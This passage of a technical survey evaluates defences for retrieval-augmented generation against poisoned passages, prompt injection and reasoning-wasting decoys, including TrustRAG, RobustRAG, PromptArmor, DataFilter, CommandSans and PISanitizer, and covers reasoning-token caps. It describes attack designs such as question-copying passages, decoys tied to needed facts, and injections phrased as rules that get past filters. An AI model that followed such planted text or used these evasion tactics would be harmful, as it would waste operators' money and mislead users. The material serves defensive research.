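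Many applications split long documents into chunks and score each chunk separately. This may give some protection against context-agnostic decoys. If the Markov decision process in the Mars article falls into its own chunk, that chunk should rank below the ones about the first human on Mars. With chunking, a false alarm also removes only a few paragraphs instead of the whole article. Kumar and colleagues gave the model the full article in their FreshQA tests, so their results don't show how much chunking would help.

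Ranking is much weaker against text written to match the question. Genuine passages seldom repeat the question they answer, so a planted passage that includes it can score higher. Reranking, in which another model reads the question together with each passage and rescores the passage, has the same weakness. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested reranking with Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article. Two attacks that planted a single passage containing the question still produced the attacker's answer 72% and 78% of the time.

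Copying the question also makes a passage easy to detect. When Jung and colleagues removed every passage that contained a near copy of the question, the existing attacks succeeded less than 12% of the time in every test. They report little effect on clean accuracy, because ordinary documents rarely repeat a user's full question. Help pages and forum threads may be exceptions, since their titles are often questions. An attacker can also stay on topic without copying the question, as Jung and colleagues' own attack did. It succeeded about three-quarters of the time on HotpotQA despite the check.

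Adding more good documents helps against false answers. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, added texts containing the correct answer to a collection, and the success rate of one attack fell from 62% to 11%. The added texts pushed planted ones down the ranking and gave the model more evidence against any that were still retrieved. Only the lower ranking would help against a decoy problem such as a Sudoku, which makes no claim for other passages to contradict. Fetching more passages per question might dilute a false claim, but it makes retrieving a decoy more likely.

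### How TrustRAG compares passages

A filter can compare passages with one another instead of judging each one only against the question. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this in two stages.

TrustRAG's first stage uses the K-means clustering algorithm to sort the fetched passages into two groups based on their embeddings. Planted passages that promote the same false answer tend to have unusually similar embeddings, so TrustRAG treats a very tight group as suspect. Before removing the group, it checks how much wording the passages share using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words two texts have in common. A single planted passage shares little wording with the clean ones grouped with it, so TrustRAG keeps the whole group to avoid losing the clean passages.

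In the second stage, a language model writes a note of under 50 words from its own knowledge of the question. It reads this note alongside the remaining passages, merges the information that agrees, and discards passages that are irrelevant, conflict with the rest or resemble manipulative instructions. It then answers from whichever source it rates as more reliable, its own knowledge or the merged material. The full process takes three model calls and about twice the usual time.

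Zhou and colleagues report clean accuracy for each stage. Two of the question sets, Natural Questions and MS MARCO, come from real web searches.

| Model | Question set | No retrieval | Retrieval, no filter | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | HotpotQA | 57% | 78% | 74% | 78% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | Natural Questions | 70% | 69% | 66% | 69% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | MS MARCO | 70% | 82% | 79% | 82% |
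| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 38% | 71% | 70% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 70% | 71% | 65% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MS MARCO | 75% | 79% | 81% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | HotpotQA | 64% | 82% | 76% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | Natural Questions | 76% | 76% | 76% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | MS MARCO | 80% | 81% | 77% | 89% |

The full system never does worse than unfiltered retrieval and often does better. The first stage alone lowers accuracy in seven of the nine rows, by up to six points. The second stage makes up the loss, probably largely by drawing on the model's memory. On Natural Questions, all three models do about as well without retrieval as with it, so even a filter that deleted every passage would look harmless there.

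To limit what models could answer from memory, Jung and colleagues used NeoQA, a set of questions about fictional content. Llama 3.1 8B answered 29.1% of them correctly with retrieval and 3.3% without. With no attack, TrustRAG removed 91% of the passages, and accuracy fell to 5.8%. On HotpotQA, it removed 13%, and accuracy fell from 49.1% to 43.7%.

Jung and colleagues had an interest in finding TrustRAG's weaknesses, since it was the strongest defence against their own attack. But they varied the threshold for treating a group of passages as suspiciously similar from 0.10 to 0.99, and accuracy on NeoQA never rose above 12.6%. A threshold of 0.99 should remove almost no groups, so much of the lost accuracy presumably comes from the second stage, where passages about invented events match nothing the model learned in training.

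### Why a single planted passage is hard to find

A clustering filter struggles to find a single planted passage because one passage does not form a cluster. When Zhou and colleagues planted one passage for every five fetched, the first stage hardly ever identified it, with an F1 score between 2 and 10 out of 100, depending on the question set and the embedding model. It also discarded 14% to 34% of the clean passages. They chose this trade-off deliberately and leave single passages to the second stage.

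GuardRAG is a newer filter with the same limit. It gives each cluster a suspicion score,

S = *r* × log(*n* + 1) / (σ + ε)

where *r* is the cluster's similarity to the question, *n* the number of passages in it, σ their average distance from its centre, and ε a small constant that prevents division by zero. GuardRAG removes the cluster with the highest score, but only considers clusters of three or more. With five planted passages per question, it removed between 87% and 100% of them. A lone passage stays in unless it happens to fall into a cluster with at least two others.

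TrustRAG's second stage can catch a single false claim because the claim conflicts with what the model knows. On Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B, it cut the success rate of one single-passage attack from 50% to 9%. A decoy problem, such as a Markov decision process, doesn't conflict with anything the model knows about the topic of the question, such as Mars. The second stage might still discard the decoy as irrelevant, but a language model has to read it first. If the operator uses the reasoning model for this step, that model may solve the decoy while deciding whether to discard it.

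### RobustRAG protects the answer but not the bill

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which gives the model each passage separately, or in small groups, and collects an answer from each. It doesn't try to identify the planted passage. In one version, it extracts the keywords from every answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword and drops the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again.

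This limits how far one passage can influence the result. In the simplest case, a multiple-choice question, suppose the clean passages give the leading option *v*₁ votes and the runner-up *v*₂. An attacker who controls *k′* passages cannot change the outcome if

*v*₁ − *v*₂ > *k′*

whatever those passages contain. The guarantee covers even an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works.

Published results conflict on whether RobustRAG stops false answers from a single passage better than TrustRAG does. In one of Zhurekbay and colleagues' tests, with GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, their attack succeeded 84% of the time with no defence, 48% with TrustRAG and 12% with RobustRAG. Zhou and colleagues, who developed TrustRAG, found that it usually did better than RobustRAG. With GPT-4o on HotpotQA, for example, one attack succeeded 6% of the time against TrustRAG and 27% against RobustRAG.

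The evidence on clean accuracy is also mixed. Xiang and colleagues found that the keyword version scored 71% with Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, against 69% for ordinary retrieval. When Zhou and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 82% to 54% on HotpotQA and from 76% to 45% on Natural Questions. A drop on HotpotQA makes sense because a single passage may not contain the full answer, and Xiang and colleagues leave such questions to future work. That doesn't explain the drop on Natural Questions. Zhou and colleagues generally fetched five passages, while Xiang and colleagues fetched ten. Having fewer answers to count may account for some of the difference between their results.

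For a decoy, the larger problem is that one of the separate calls still has to read it. Suppose an ordinary query takes R reasoning tokens and a decoy adds D. With *m* separate calls, each about as long as the ordinary query, the total is roughly

*m*R + D

compared with R + D when there is no defence. For o1 on SQuAD, R was 160 and D about 7,280. Ten calls would bring the total to about 8,900 tokens and raise the token multiple from 46 to 56, and every clean query would cost about ten times its usual reasoning.

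Separating the passages could still help if the operator cancelled any call that ran much longer than the others. The system would lose one answer out of ten, and the remaining nine would usually be enough. Xiang and colleagues designed RobustRAG to prevent false answers and did not test it this way.

### A retrieval filter against an overthinking attack

One experiment measured how a retrieval filter affects reasoning tokens. In *CODE*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) planted one passage per question in a collection and tested five commercial reasoning models. Each passage made contradictory claims about the number the user had asked for, and the models used up tokens trying to reconcile them. Strictly speaking, this is an overthinking attack without a decoy, because the passage contained no unrelated puzzle, but the planted text is on topic, as in a context-aware decoy.

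The questions all asked for a number, and 200 came from each of HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two sets that require combining several facts. Each planted passage kept the names and phrasing of its question, and the retriever returned it every time. Reasoning tokens rose by a factor of 5 to 25 across the two sets.

Zhang and colleagues then added a filter "in the spirit of TrustRAG", which scored passages and removed some before the model saw them. These are the HotpotQA results:

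| Model | Accuracy, no attack | Token multiple, attacked | Accuracy, attacked | Token multiple, attacked and filtered | Accuracy, attacked and filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50% | 20.8 | 75% | 5.3 | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57% | 6.9 | 72% | 4.0 | 71% |
| Qwen-Plus | 54% | 24.7 | 78% | 4.0 | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 10.4 | 62% | 8.4 | 52% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 7.6 | 81% | 4.1 | 75% |

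The filter removed about 88% of the extra reasoning for Qwen-Plus and 78% for DeepSeek-R1, but only about half for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1, and 21% for Gemini. No model came close to the amount of reasoning it used without an attack. Even Qwen-Plus averaged about 8,900 reasoning tokens per question with the filter, compared with 2,250 without an attack.

It isn't clear how the filter achieved this. Zhang and colleagues write that most planted passages still got through, but they don't give the share. If more than half had got through with their usual effect, DeepSeek-R1's multiple should have stayed at about 11 or higher, but it fell to 5.3. Either fewer passages got through than they describe, or those that did caused less reasoning than usual. The large differences between models are also odd, because a filter that compares only embeddings would remove the same passages for every model.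 The filter may have used the answering model's own judgement, as TrustRAG's second stage does.

### Did the filter cost accuracy, or remove a hint?

The attack raised accuracy on all five models, and by 25 points on DeepSeek-R1, which is strange for a text designed only to waste effort. The losses in the last column can therefore mislead if read on their own. With the filter on, DeepSeek-R1 lost 11 points of accuracy and Gemini lost 10.

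The planted passage probably contained the answer. According to the paper's appendix, one of the conflicting numbers equalled a "reference claim" that anchored the passage, and the others were slightly lower. Zhang and colleagues don't explicitly say that the reference claim was the correct answer, but the results fit that reading. Without the attack, the models did worse on MuSiQue than on HotpotQA, and every model gained more from the planted passage on MuSiQue, where DeepSeek-R1 rose from 35% to 69%.

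Qwen-Plus seems to have benefited from having the passage rather than from reasoning about it for longer, though longer reasoning could also have helped. When prompts asked the model to be brief but left the passage in place, the token multiple fell to about 3 and accuracy stayed between 79% and 84%. With the filter, the multiple was slightly higher, but accuracy was 71%.

If so, part of the accuracy that filtering appears to lose comes from removing a hint that an unpoisoned collection would not have contained. With the filter on, all five models scored at least as well under attack as they had with no attack and no filter. The filter may still do harm, because any planted passages it missed would have kept helping the models, which could hide the loss of useful clean passages.

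Gemini's result gives some reason to suspect such a loss. Nearly four-fifths of the extra reasoning remained, which suggests that most of the planted passages were still present, but almost all of the gain in accuracy disappeared. The filter may have removed passages needed to answer the questions while leaving the planted one in. With 200 questions, though, a ten-point drop could be partly due to chance.

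Running the filter on the same questions with nothing planted would help to settle this, but *CODE* doesn't report accuracy for that test. Zhou and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of the possible harm. With no attack, TrustRAG's first stage discarded between 18% and 24% of the passages retrieved for HotpotQA. At those rates, a question that depends on two particular passages would lose at least one of them between 18% and 48% of the time, depending on how often the filter drops both. The harm would fall mostly on questions about recent events and private documents, which a model can't answer from memory.

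## Why do filters delete the content they are meant to protect, and can they cut more precisely?

A filter that trims a retrieved page has to select the relevant sentences before anyone has worked out the answer. This is easy when one sentence contains the answer and repeats words from the question, but much harder when the answer follows from several remarks that look incidental on their own.

### Judging relevance before the reasoning

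Suppose a user asks who took a letter from the study, Anna or Bruno, and the retrieved story has these sentences scattered through it:

- Bruno had quarrelled with the owner about the letter.
- The letter lay on top of the tallest bookcase.
- A neighbour had borrowed the only ladder that morning.
- At dinner, Bruno asked Anna to reach down the plates for him.

The full story points to Anna, who is tall enough to reach the letter without a ladder. A filter looking for text about the theft would keep the quarrel and the bookcase, but it could easily drop the sentences about the ladder and the plates, since neither mentions the letter. The trimmed story points to Bruno, so the reasoning model may reason correctly and still name the wrong person.

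Small losses add up when an answer needs several clues. If each of *n* clues survives the filter with probability *p*, and the filter's mistakes are independent, the chance that all of them survive is

*p*ⁿ

If a filter keeps each clue with probability *p* = 0.9, independently of the others, it keeps all five clues with probability 0.59, so about two questions in five lose something they need. The mistakes may not be independent. If the filter tends to lose all five clues together, the probability of keeping them all could be as high as 0.9, and if it never loses two from the same story, that probability falls to 0.5. With independent mistakes, keeping all five clues 95% of the time would require keeping each one about 99% of the time.

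Repetition makes it much more likely that all the clues survive filtering. If a page gives every clue twice and the two copies survive independently, each clue survives with probability 0.99 and all five with probability 0.95. Encyclopaedia articles often repeat their main facts, but MuSR's stories give each clue once, as a mystery writer would, and spread the implicit evidence over a long narrative.

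A better filter could avoid deleting needed sentences by solving the mystery first and keeping the sentences it used. But it would be doing the reasoning model's job, with the decoy still in the text.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. With no attack, TrustRAG's clustering stage lowered accuracy for all three models that Zhou and colleagues tested on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one article. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested *PISanitizer*, which looks for injected commands and ignores relevance. On clean HotpotQA documents, the answers had an F1 score of 0.59 with or without it. The comparison suggests that judging relevance is what lowers accuracy, although PISanitizer may have found nothing to cut in most of the clean documents. Running an ordinary relevance filter on MuSR stories with no decoy would be a much more direct test.

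### When the decoy contains the evidence

An attacker can make a decoy harder to filter out by tying it to facts the model needs. To write a context-aware decoy, Kumar and colleagues identify the facts needed to answer most questions about a document, then make access to those facts appear to depend on solving the decoy. If a needed fact and a decoy calculation share a sentence, a filter that works sentence by sentence must keep or delete both.

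Kumar and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a filter on MuSR stories that contained decoys. The clean input (story and question together) averaged 1,174 tokens, and the filtered input averaged 418 when the decoy was context-aware. The filter therefore removed at least 756 tokens of genuine text, or 64%, and more if any of the decoy remained. The model's reasoning fell to 454 tokens, below the 544 it used with no attack. Accuracy fell from 60% to either 30% or 40%, as the paper's table and text give different figures.

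The attacker's design probably explains only part of this loss, because a filter that misjudged relevance would have shortened the stories even without a decoy.

### Keeping the decoy and deleting the story

With a context-agnostic decoy, GPT-4o seems to have made the opposite mistake. The decoy added about 346 tokens, raising the average input from 1,174 tokens to 1,520. Filtering cut this to 378. If the whole decoy survived, only 32 tokens were left for everything else, and a MuSR question alone takes about 15.

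Two other results fit this reading. The model still spent 3,034 reasoning tokens, compared with 3,710 with the unfiltered page. Its answers scored 0% for contextual correctness, meaning they were entirely about the decoy.

This is an inference from averages, since Kumar and colleagues do not report what the filtered texts contained. They write that a language-model filter removes their decoys effectively, which fits the context-aware result better than this one. GPT-4o might also have rewritten the page, or started solving the problem itself, and returned a mixture. But if no answer contained a claim about the story, it seems unlikely that much of the story survived. All the accuracies in this test are multiples of 10%, which suggests that it used very few questions.

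The wording of the decoy may explain the mistake. Context-agnostic decoys include a claim that the reader needs the solution to use the rest of the page. A filter looking for essential material could treat that claim as true and rank the decoy above the story. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) observed something similar with a different filter and different attacks in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*. Some of the injections that got past that filter were worded as a necessary step in the user's task.

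### How memory and guessing hide the loss

A model's memory can hide what a filter deletes, and a rough formula gives the size of the effect. Let *A* be accuracy with full retrieval, *A*₀ accuracy with no retrieval at all, and *L* the share of questions for which the filter removes needed text. If losing that text puts the model back where it would have been without retrieval, then

measured loss = *L* × (*A* − *A*₀)

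GPT-4o scored 82% on HotpotQA with retrieval and 64% without in Zhou and colleagues' tests. A filter that removed needed text from 40% of the questions would therefore lower accuracy by only about 7 points.

The formula can also estimate *L* from a measured loss. TrustRAG's effect on the fictional NeoQA questions gives *L* = (29.1 − 5.8) / (29.1 − 3.3), or about 90%, close to the 91% of passages that TrustRAG removed. The agreement is partly luck, since losing one passage doesn't always lose the answer, but it suggests that the formula is a reasonable first correction. It will understate *L* where the remaining text misleads, as in the letter case, because the model can then do worse than with no text.

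Guessing has a similar effect. The MuSR murder mystery that Kumar and colleagues print has two suspects, so on questions like it, a model could still guess correctly half the time after a filter deleted the whole story.

Researchers often test the removal of injected text on familiar questions. *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025) takes its documents from two factual question sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA. These sets are convenient for checking whether an injection has been removed, but they could easily hide losses of this kind.

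### Using the filter to spoil the answer

Decoys are supposed to leave the model's answer unchanged, but a filter gives the attacker a way to make it wrong. Kumar and colleagues list this as one aim of the context-aware decoy, which is meant to either get past a defence or lower accuracy when the defence works.

After filtering, the context-agnostic decoy produced answers about the wrong problem, which any user would spot. The context-aware decoy did less noticeable damage, producing answers that kept to the question but were more often wrong. Token counts would not have revealed this attack either, because the model used slightly fewer reasoning tokens than normal. The filter removed the large bill and unusual token count that the operator could have investigated, and left some users with wrong answers.

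Decoys that waste a few cents of reasoning are a nuisance to the operator, but a filter that deletes needed content can cause a wrong answer, which can matter a great deal to the person who asked. In an application that answers questions about contracts or medical records, a relevance filter could easily do more harm than the decoys it removes.

### Cutting only the injected passage

A safer filter would keep everything by default and delete only what looks injected. This matters most on clean pages, where a relevance filter still cuts heavily because it removes any sentence that doesn't look relevant. The safer filter should leave most clean pages untouched. If it wrongly deleted one needed clue in 200, all five clues in a mystery would survive 97.5% of the time.

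Researchers have built several such tools against ordinary prompt injection, and they find the injected passage in quite different ways.

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) asks a general language model whether a text contains an injected prompt and, if it does, has the model copy it out. PromptArmor then searches the original text for the copied words and deletes the match. The model's copy may differ slightly in spacing or punctuation, so the search allows any characters between one word and the next. This could also make it delete too much. If the gaps have no length limit and the injected passage begins with "The", the match could start at the first "The" on the page and run to the end of the injection.

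DataFilter, from Wang and colleagues, is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that reads the user's request and the retrieved text, then writes a cleaned copy of the text. Its developers took about 19,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of tasks, and planted one example's task inside another's text. They trained the model to return the text without the planted task, and included untouched texts so that it would also learn to copy harmless material in full.

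An early version of the filter that did not receive the user's request stopped every attack in one benchmark by deleting every sentence that resembled an instruction, including ones the user needed. For example, a user may want a summary of the commands in an emailed to-do list. Some early versions also invented an ending after a deletion or repeated the text endlessly. The developers had to train out these faults, which a tool that only deletes text cannot have.

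*CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) uses a much smaller model, with 279 million parameters, to classify each token by whether it belongs to an instruction to an AI system, and deletes the tokens that do. If an email asks its human recipient to post a form and pay a bill, CommandSans should leave both requests in place. If the same email tells the recipient's AI assistant to forward bank statements, CommandSans should delete only that sentence. The classifying model cannot follow instructions, so it is harder to attack than a filter that can.

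PISanitizer uses attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. The tool gives a small model the document, tells it to do whatever the document asks, and lets it produce a single token. If *a* is the attention weight from that output token to document token *k*, in layer *l* and attention head *h*, and each layer has *H* heads, the score of token *k* is

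*s*ₖ = max over *l* of (1/*H*) × Σₕ *a*ₖ(*l*, *h*)

PISanitizer smooths these scores along the text, joins nearby peaks into one passage and deletes the passage with the highest peak if that peak exceeds a threshold. It repeats this up to five times, in case the page contains several injections. Geng and colleagues point out that attackers face a trade-off, because wording that compels the model more strongly should also draw more attention and so be easier to find.

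### What the precise tools cost on clean text

AgentDojo is the closest thing to a common test. In this benchmark, an AI agent carries out 97 tasks, such as managing email, booking travel or making bank payments, while some of the data it reads contains injected commands. The attack in this table presents the attacker's command as an urgent message that the agent must deal with first.

| Tool | Model protected | Clean task success, without → with tool | Attack success, without → with tool |
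|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | GPT-4o | 81.4% → 72.2% | 42.2% → 2.5% |
| DataFilter | GPT-4o | 81.4% → 79.4% | 42.2% → 0.2% |
| CommandSans | GPT-4o | 69.1% → 74.2% | 34.7% → 5.8% |
| CommandSans | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.7% → 84.5% | 5.0% → 1.2% |
| CommandSans | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4% → 68.0% | 16.0% → 2.5% |
| CommandSans, retrained | GPT-4o | 69.1% → 77.3% | 34.7% → 3.5% |
| CommandSans, retrained | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.7% → 84.5% | 5.0% → 0.7% |
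| CommandSans, retrained | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4% → 74.2% | 16.0% → 0.8% |

The first two rows come from Wang and colleagues, and the rest from Das and colleagues. The retrained version of CommandSans learned from synthetic attacks as well as harmless data.

Small differences in the clean column mean little. With 97 tasks, DataFilter's two-point loss is two tasks. GPT-4o without any tool scored 81.4% in one paper and 69.1% in the other, a bigger gap than most of the supposed effects. GPT-4o also did better with CommandSans than without it, though deleting text from clean data has no obvious benefit. Gemini's 11-point drop is harder to dismiss, and an operator using Gemini would want to repeat that test, although Das and colleagues describe the overall loss as insignificant. All these tools are still far better than blocking. With a detector that stopped the agent whenever it flagged something,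 GPT-4o completed 7% of the clean tasks.

PromptArmor's results conflict. Shi and colleagues found that with GPT-4.1 it wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean tool results and missed 0.13% of contaminated ones. Wang and colleagues measured a nine-point drop in an agent's success on clean tasks, which is more than error rates that low should cause, even if each task involves several tool results. They attribute the drop to the removal of harmless content. Their version may be worse than the original, because they had to rebuild PromptArmor when its code was not public, and they changed its prompt. Their figure is still the better evidence on clean tasks, since the original paper reports task success only under attack.

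PromptArmor's accuracy depends heavily on the model it uses. With GPT-3.5, it wrongly flagged 11% of clean results and missed 16% of contaminated ones. With the smallest Qwen3 model, it flagged 63% of clean results when the model answered directly, and missed 76% of contaminated ones when the model reasoned first. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model brought both error rates close to zero.

Das and colleagues also compared texts before and after cleaning on SEP, a benchmark of texts with instructions planted in them. In 82% of cases, the cleaned text exactly matched the original text without the planted instructions. Most of the other differences were probably small, since the average ROUGE-L similarity was 0.95 for the first version of CommandSans. But even a small deletion can matter, for instance if it removes a "not", and the comparison doesn't measure whether a model could still answer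 questions from the text.

PISanitizer has the best results. Geng and colleagues tested it on six kinds of long document, including research papers, government reports, news and computer code, with 100 examples of each. With Llama 3.1 8B answering, all six scores on clean documents stayed the same to two decimal places. When an attack combined several known tricks, PISanitizer cut the attack's success rate on HotpotQA from 66% to 1%.

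These documents contain fairly few instructions, however. PISanitizer's small model is prompted to follow any instructions in the text, so the tool might well delete the installation steps from a README file. CommandSans could similarly delete legitimate content from legal and financial documents. *PARSE* (2026), which proposes a filter for professional documents, suggests that a tagger without knowledge of the field may mistake a contract's "shall" for an injected command. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, and nobody had tested CommandSans on such documents.

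### Would these tools remove a decoy?

None of the papers on these four tools tests them on decoys. The papers mostly use injected commands with a visible result, such as a payment, a forwarded email or a fixed phrase in the answer. A decoy causes a long calculation that the user never sees, so a test would have to count reasoning tokens.

SEP is the closest match to a decoy attack. It plants harmless instructions and questions, and the attack succeeds if the model answers them. Solving a decoy, however, takes thousands of tokens and hardly shows in the reply.

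On SEP, tools that look for instructions did much better than tools that look for malice. Das and colleagues trained two models of the same kind. The one trained to find instructions to an AI cut the attack's success rate from 68% to 9%, while the one trained to find malicious injections cut it only to 65%. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they protected Llama 3.1 8B. PromptArmor cut the success rate to 2% when the planted text told the model to ignore its earlier instructions, but 22% of attacks still worked when the text was a plain request with no such phrase. DataFilter held the rate to about 2% in both cases. It was trained on texts with unrelated, mostly harmless tasks inserted into them, and context-agnostic decoys largely fit that description.

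PromptArmor might do better if its prompt described decoys, but a broader description can also increase false positives. When Shi and colleagues added a definition of prompt injection to GPT-3.5's prompt, missed attacks fell from 60% to 16%, but false positives rose from 0.06% to 11%. The same change made little difference to newer models, so a strong model may be able to use a description of decoys without producing more false positives.

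A filter may not need to remove the whole decoy. In one part of their tests, Das and colleagues found that CommandSans deleted the instructions planted in computer code but left the malicious code behind. That is a serious failure when the code itself is dangerous, but deleting only the instructions could be enough to disarm a decoy. The ReasoningBomb puzzles, which came without an instruction to solve them, lengthened o1's reasoning only slightly when the user had asked about something else. Deleting the sentence that tells the model to solve a Sudoku, but leaving the grid, might therefore prevent most of the extra reasoning with very little risk to the rest of the page. This needs testing, because the comparison did not use OverThink's puzzles.

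PISanitizer would probably make this sort of partial cut. It deletes the stretch of text that draws the most attention from the model, which may include the instruction but only part of a decoy more than 300 tokens long. Attackers should still gain little by making the decoy less compelling to avoid deletion, since a decoy that fails to compel the model adds little reasoning.

Context-aware decoys are likely to be much harder to filter out, because they can describe a calculation as the way to obtain a fact without giving an instruction. *PARSE* notes that token-level tagging is untested on attacks that have no instruction-like wording. CommandSans is designed to ignore requests to human readers, which protects real textbook exercises but would also protect a decoy written as one. DataFilter can compare the text with the user's request, so it is more likely to detect that a question about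 Mars needs no such calculation. But it is also instructed to keep only relevant content that directly supports the user's task, so it could make the same mistakes as an ordinary relevance filter on a mystery with scattered clues. Neither of its two clean benchmarks was built to reveal those mistakes.

DataFilter is inexpensive to run, adding about $0.0005 and less than 0.6 seconds to an average AgentDojo task. A decoy adds about 3 cents to the cost of a GPT-5 query on FreshQA, so if filtering cost the same there, it would pay for itself by stopping a decoy in roughly one query in 60. A long article would cost more to filter because DataFilter writes out the whole text again. PISanitizer needs only one output token per pass and takes about 1.8 seconds on a text of several thousand tokens.

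### Attackers who adapt to the tool

All of these results could be much worse against an attacker who knows the filter and keeps trying. Wang and colleagues report a test in which a strong language model with full knowledge of the defence repeatedly rewrote injections and kept the versions that worked best. The attack succeeded 83% of the time against DataFilter and 93% against PromptArmor, compared with 100% with no defence. Simpler attacks, in which people wrote messages to deceive DataFilter directly, succeeded at most 1% of the time.

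Shi and colleagues found PromptArmor far more effective. They used an automated tool to generate and refine attack templates against the defended agent, and the five best templates succeeded only 0.34% of the time. The gap between 0.34% and 93% is probably due more to the strength of the search than to PromptArmor itself, although the two tests also used different versions of the defence. The 93% figure is the better guide to what a determined attacker can achieve.

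Human attackers tested CommandSans. They knew how the agent worked and had its source code, but not the trained model's weights, and they could see which parts of their emails the tool had deleted. Under 3% of their 360 attempts succeeded, compared with 34% without the tool. Das and colleagues identified two methods that worked. One exploited the way the model splits words into tokens, and retraining blocked all the examples that had succeeded. The other phrased a command as a rule rather than an order, which remains a weakness of any tool that searches for instructions. Only one attempt succeeded that way, but context-aware decoys already use similar indirect wording.

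Defenders benefit from the fact that attackers have little financial reason to refine a decoy. Using a strong language model to search for a better version of an injection costs money each time. An attacker may accept that cost to steal data or redirect a payment, but a decoy earns its author nothing and costs the operator a few cents per read. The effort makes sense mainly for pages that very many people retrieve, and an operator can afford to have a person check those.

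## Can the system limit or watch the reasoning instead of cleaning the input?

An operator can leave the decoy in the retrieved page and limit how long the model reasons about it. This avoids removing information the model needs, but the model may run out of tokens before it reaches an answer.

### What a hard cap stops

A hard cap ends the model's output after a fixed number of tokens. It doesn't need to recognise a decoy, so it works even on attacks that nobody has thought of yet. If an ordinary query takes R reasoning tokens, a decoy adds D and the cap is C, the model spends

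min(R + D, C)

and the token multiple cannot exceed C / R. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* contrasts such enforced limits with training that merely encourages shorter reasoning, which guarantees no maximum against an attacker who adapts.

Caps on reasoning tokens suit applications whose legitimate queries are short and similar. Kumar and colleagues found that o1 averaged 565 reasoning tokens on FreshQA without an attack (standard deviation 558) and 7,146 with one (standard deviation 984). A cap of 2,000 tokens would not affect most legitimate queries, and it would limit attacked queries to about 3.5 times the normal average instead of 13 times. At o1's prices, the reasoning on an attacked query would cost 12 cents instead of 43.

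The user may get no answer, though, because context-agnostic decoys instruct the model to deal with the puzzle first, and after 2,000 tokens it has probably not started on the question. The cap then turns an attack that only raised costs into one that denies service. An automatic retry with the same page would run into the decoy again and add the cost of another 2,000 tokens.

A better fallback is to run the query again without the retrieved page. That brings the total to about C + R, or 2,565 tokens in this example, about a third of what the decoy would have used, but the model then has to answer from memory. Someone running an open model could instead cut the reasoning short and make the model answer at once. The model would still get the question about Mars right, but it would probably get a murder mystery wrong if it had spent all its tokens on the decoy.

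### A cap that stops a decoy and a proof

In the Mars example, a 4,000-token cap would have saved 6,624 of the 10,624 tokens the model used under the context-agnostic attack, or about 40 cents at o1's price.

The same application might also receive a hard mathematics problem. *Inducing Overthink* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models write about ordinary problems when they are not under attack. On the MATH set of competition problems, Alibaba's Qwen3-Thinking averaged 3,618 tokens, and its longest response took 9,016. A cap of 4,000 tokens would have stopped that longest response 44% of the way through. A cap just high enough to let it finish would save only about 1,600 of the decoy's tokens.

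Models often keep re-solving a problem after they have found the right answer, so a cap can cut a solution short without losing that answer. Accuracy should therefore fall by less than the share of solutions the cap cuts short, provided the system can still extract an answer.

Operators also have to set caps separately for each model. On the same MATH problems, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 355 tokens, OpenAI's o3 averaged 416 and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 2,889. Even under attack, o3 averaged 1,618, less than half of what Qwen3-Thinking used on unmodified problems. If an operator switches models and keeps the old cap, it may cut off ordinary answers or never take effect.

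### Effort settings

Some providers let developers set a model's reasoning effort. Kumar and colleagues tested o1's three settings with context-agnostic decoys on five FreshQA questions. The last column compares each token count under attack with the default setting's 751 tokens, so that the comparison includes any reduction from using a lower setting.

| Effort | Tokens, no attack | Tokens, attacked | Multiple at the same setting | Multiple of the default with no attack |
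|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 345 | 4,940 | 14.3 | 6.6 |
| Medium (default) | 751 | 7,313 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| High | 806 | 10,176 | 12.6 | 13.5 |

Setting reasoning effort to low instead of medium saves about 14 cents per attacked query. It doesn't reduce the ratio of attacked to normal reasoning length, because it shortens normal reasoning by 54% and attacked reasoning by only 32%. This is probably because the decoy, a Markov decision process, takes a certain amount of arithmetic to solve at any effort setting. The test used only five questions, so the percentages are imprecise. Kumar and colleagues don't report accuracy for each setting, so it's unclear how much accuracy low effort loses on questions without a decoy.

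### Why the budget should come from the user's question

An application could also choose the reasoning effort for each query, using less for easy questions and more for hard ones. If the component that chooses reads the retrieved page, the attacker can influence the choice by adding a long calculation that makes the page look difficult, or a statement that the question needs careful work. In the o1 test, moving an attacked query from low effort to high would have doubled its reasoning, to 29 times what the same query needed at low effort without the attack.

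Kumar and colleagues therefore suggest estimating the effort from trusted text such as the user's question, which the attacker did not write. They didn't test this, and the question often gives little indication of how hard the task is. Questions in SQuAD and MuSR average about 12 and 15 tokens, yet o1 uses about eight times as much reasoning on a MuSR murder mystery as on a SQuAD question. A system could learn that murder mystery questions need more reasoning. It would have more trouble estimating the effort for "What does clause 14 mean for us?", which may need 200 tokens or 5,000 depending on the contract.

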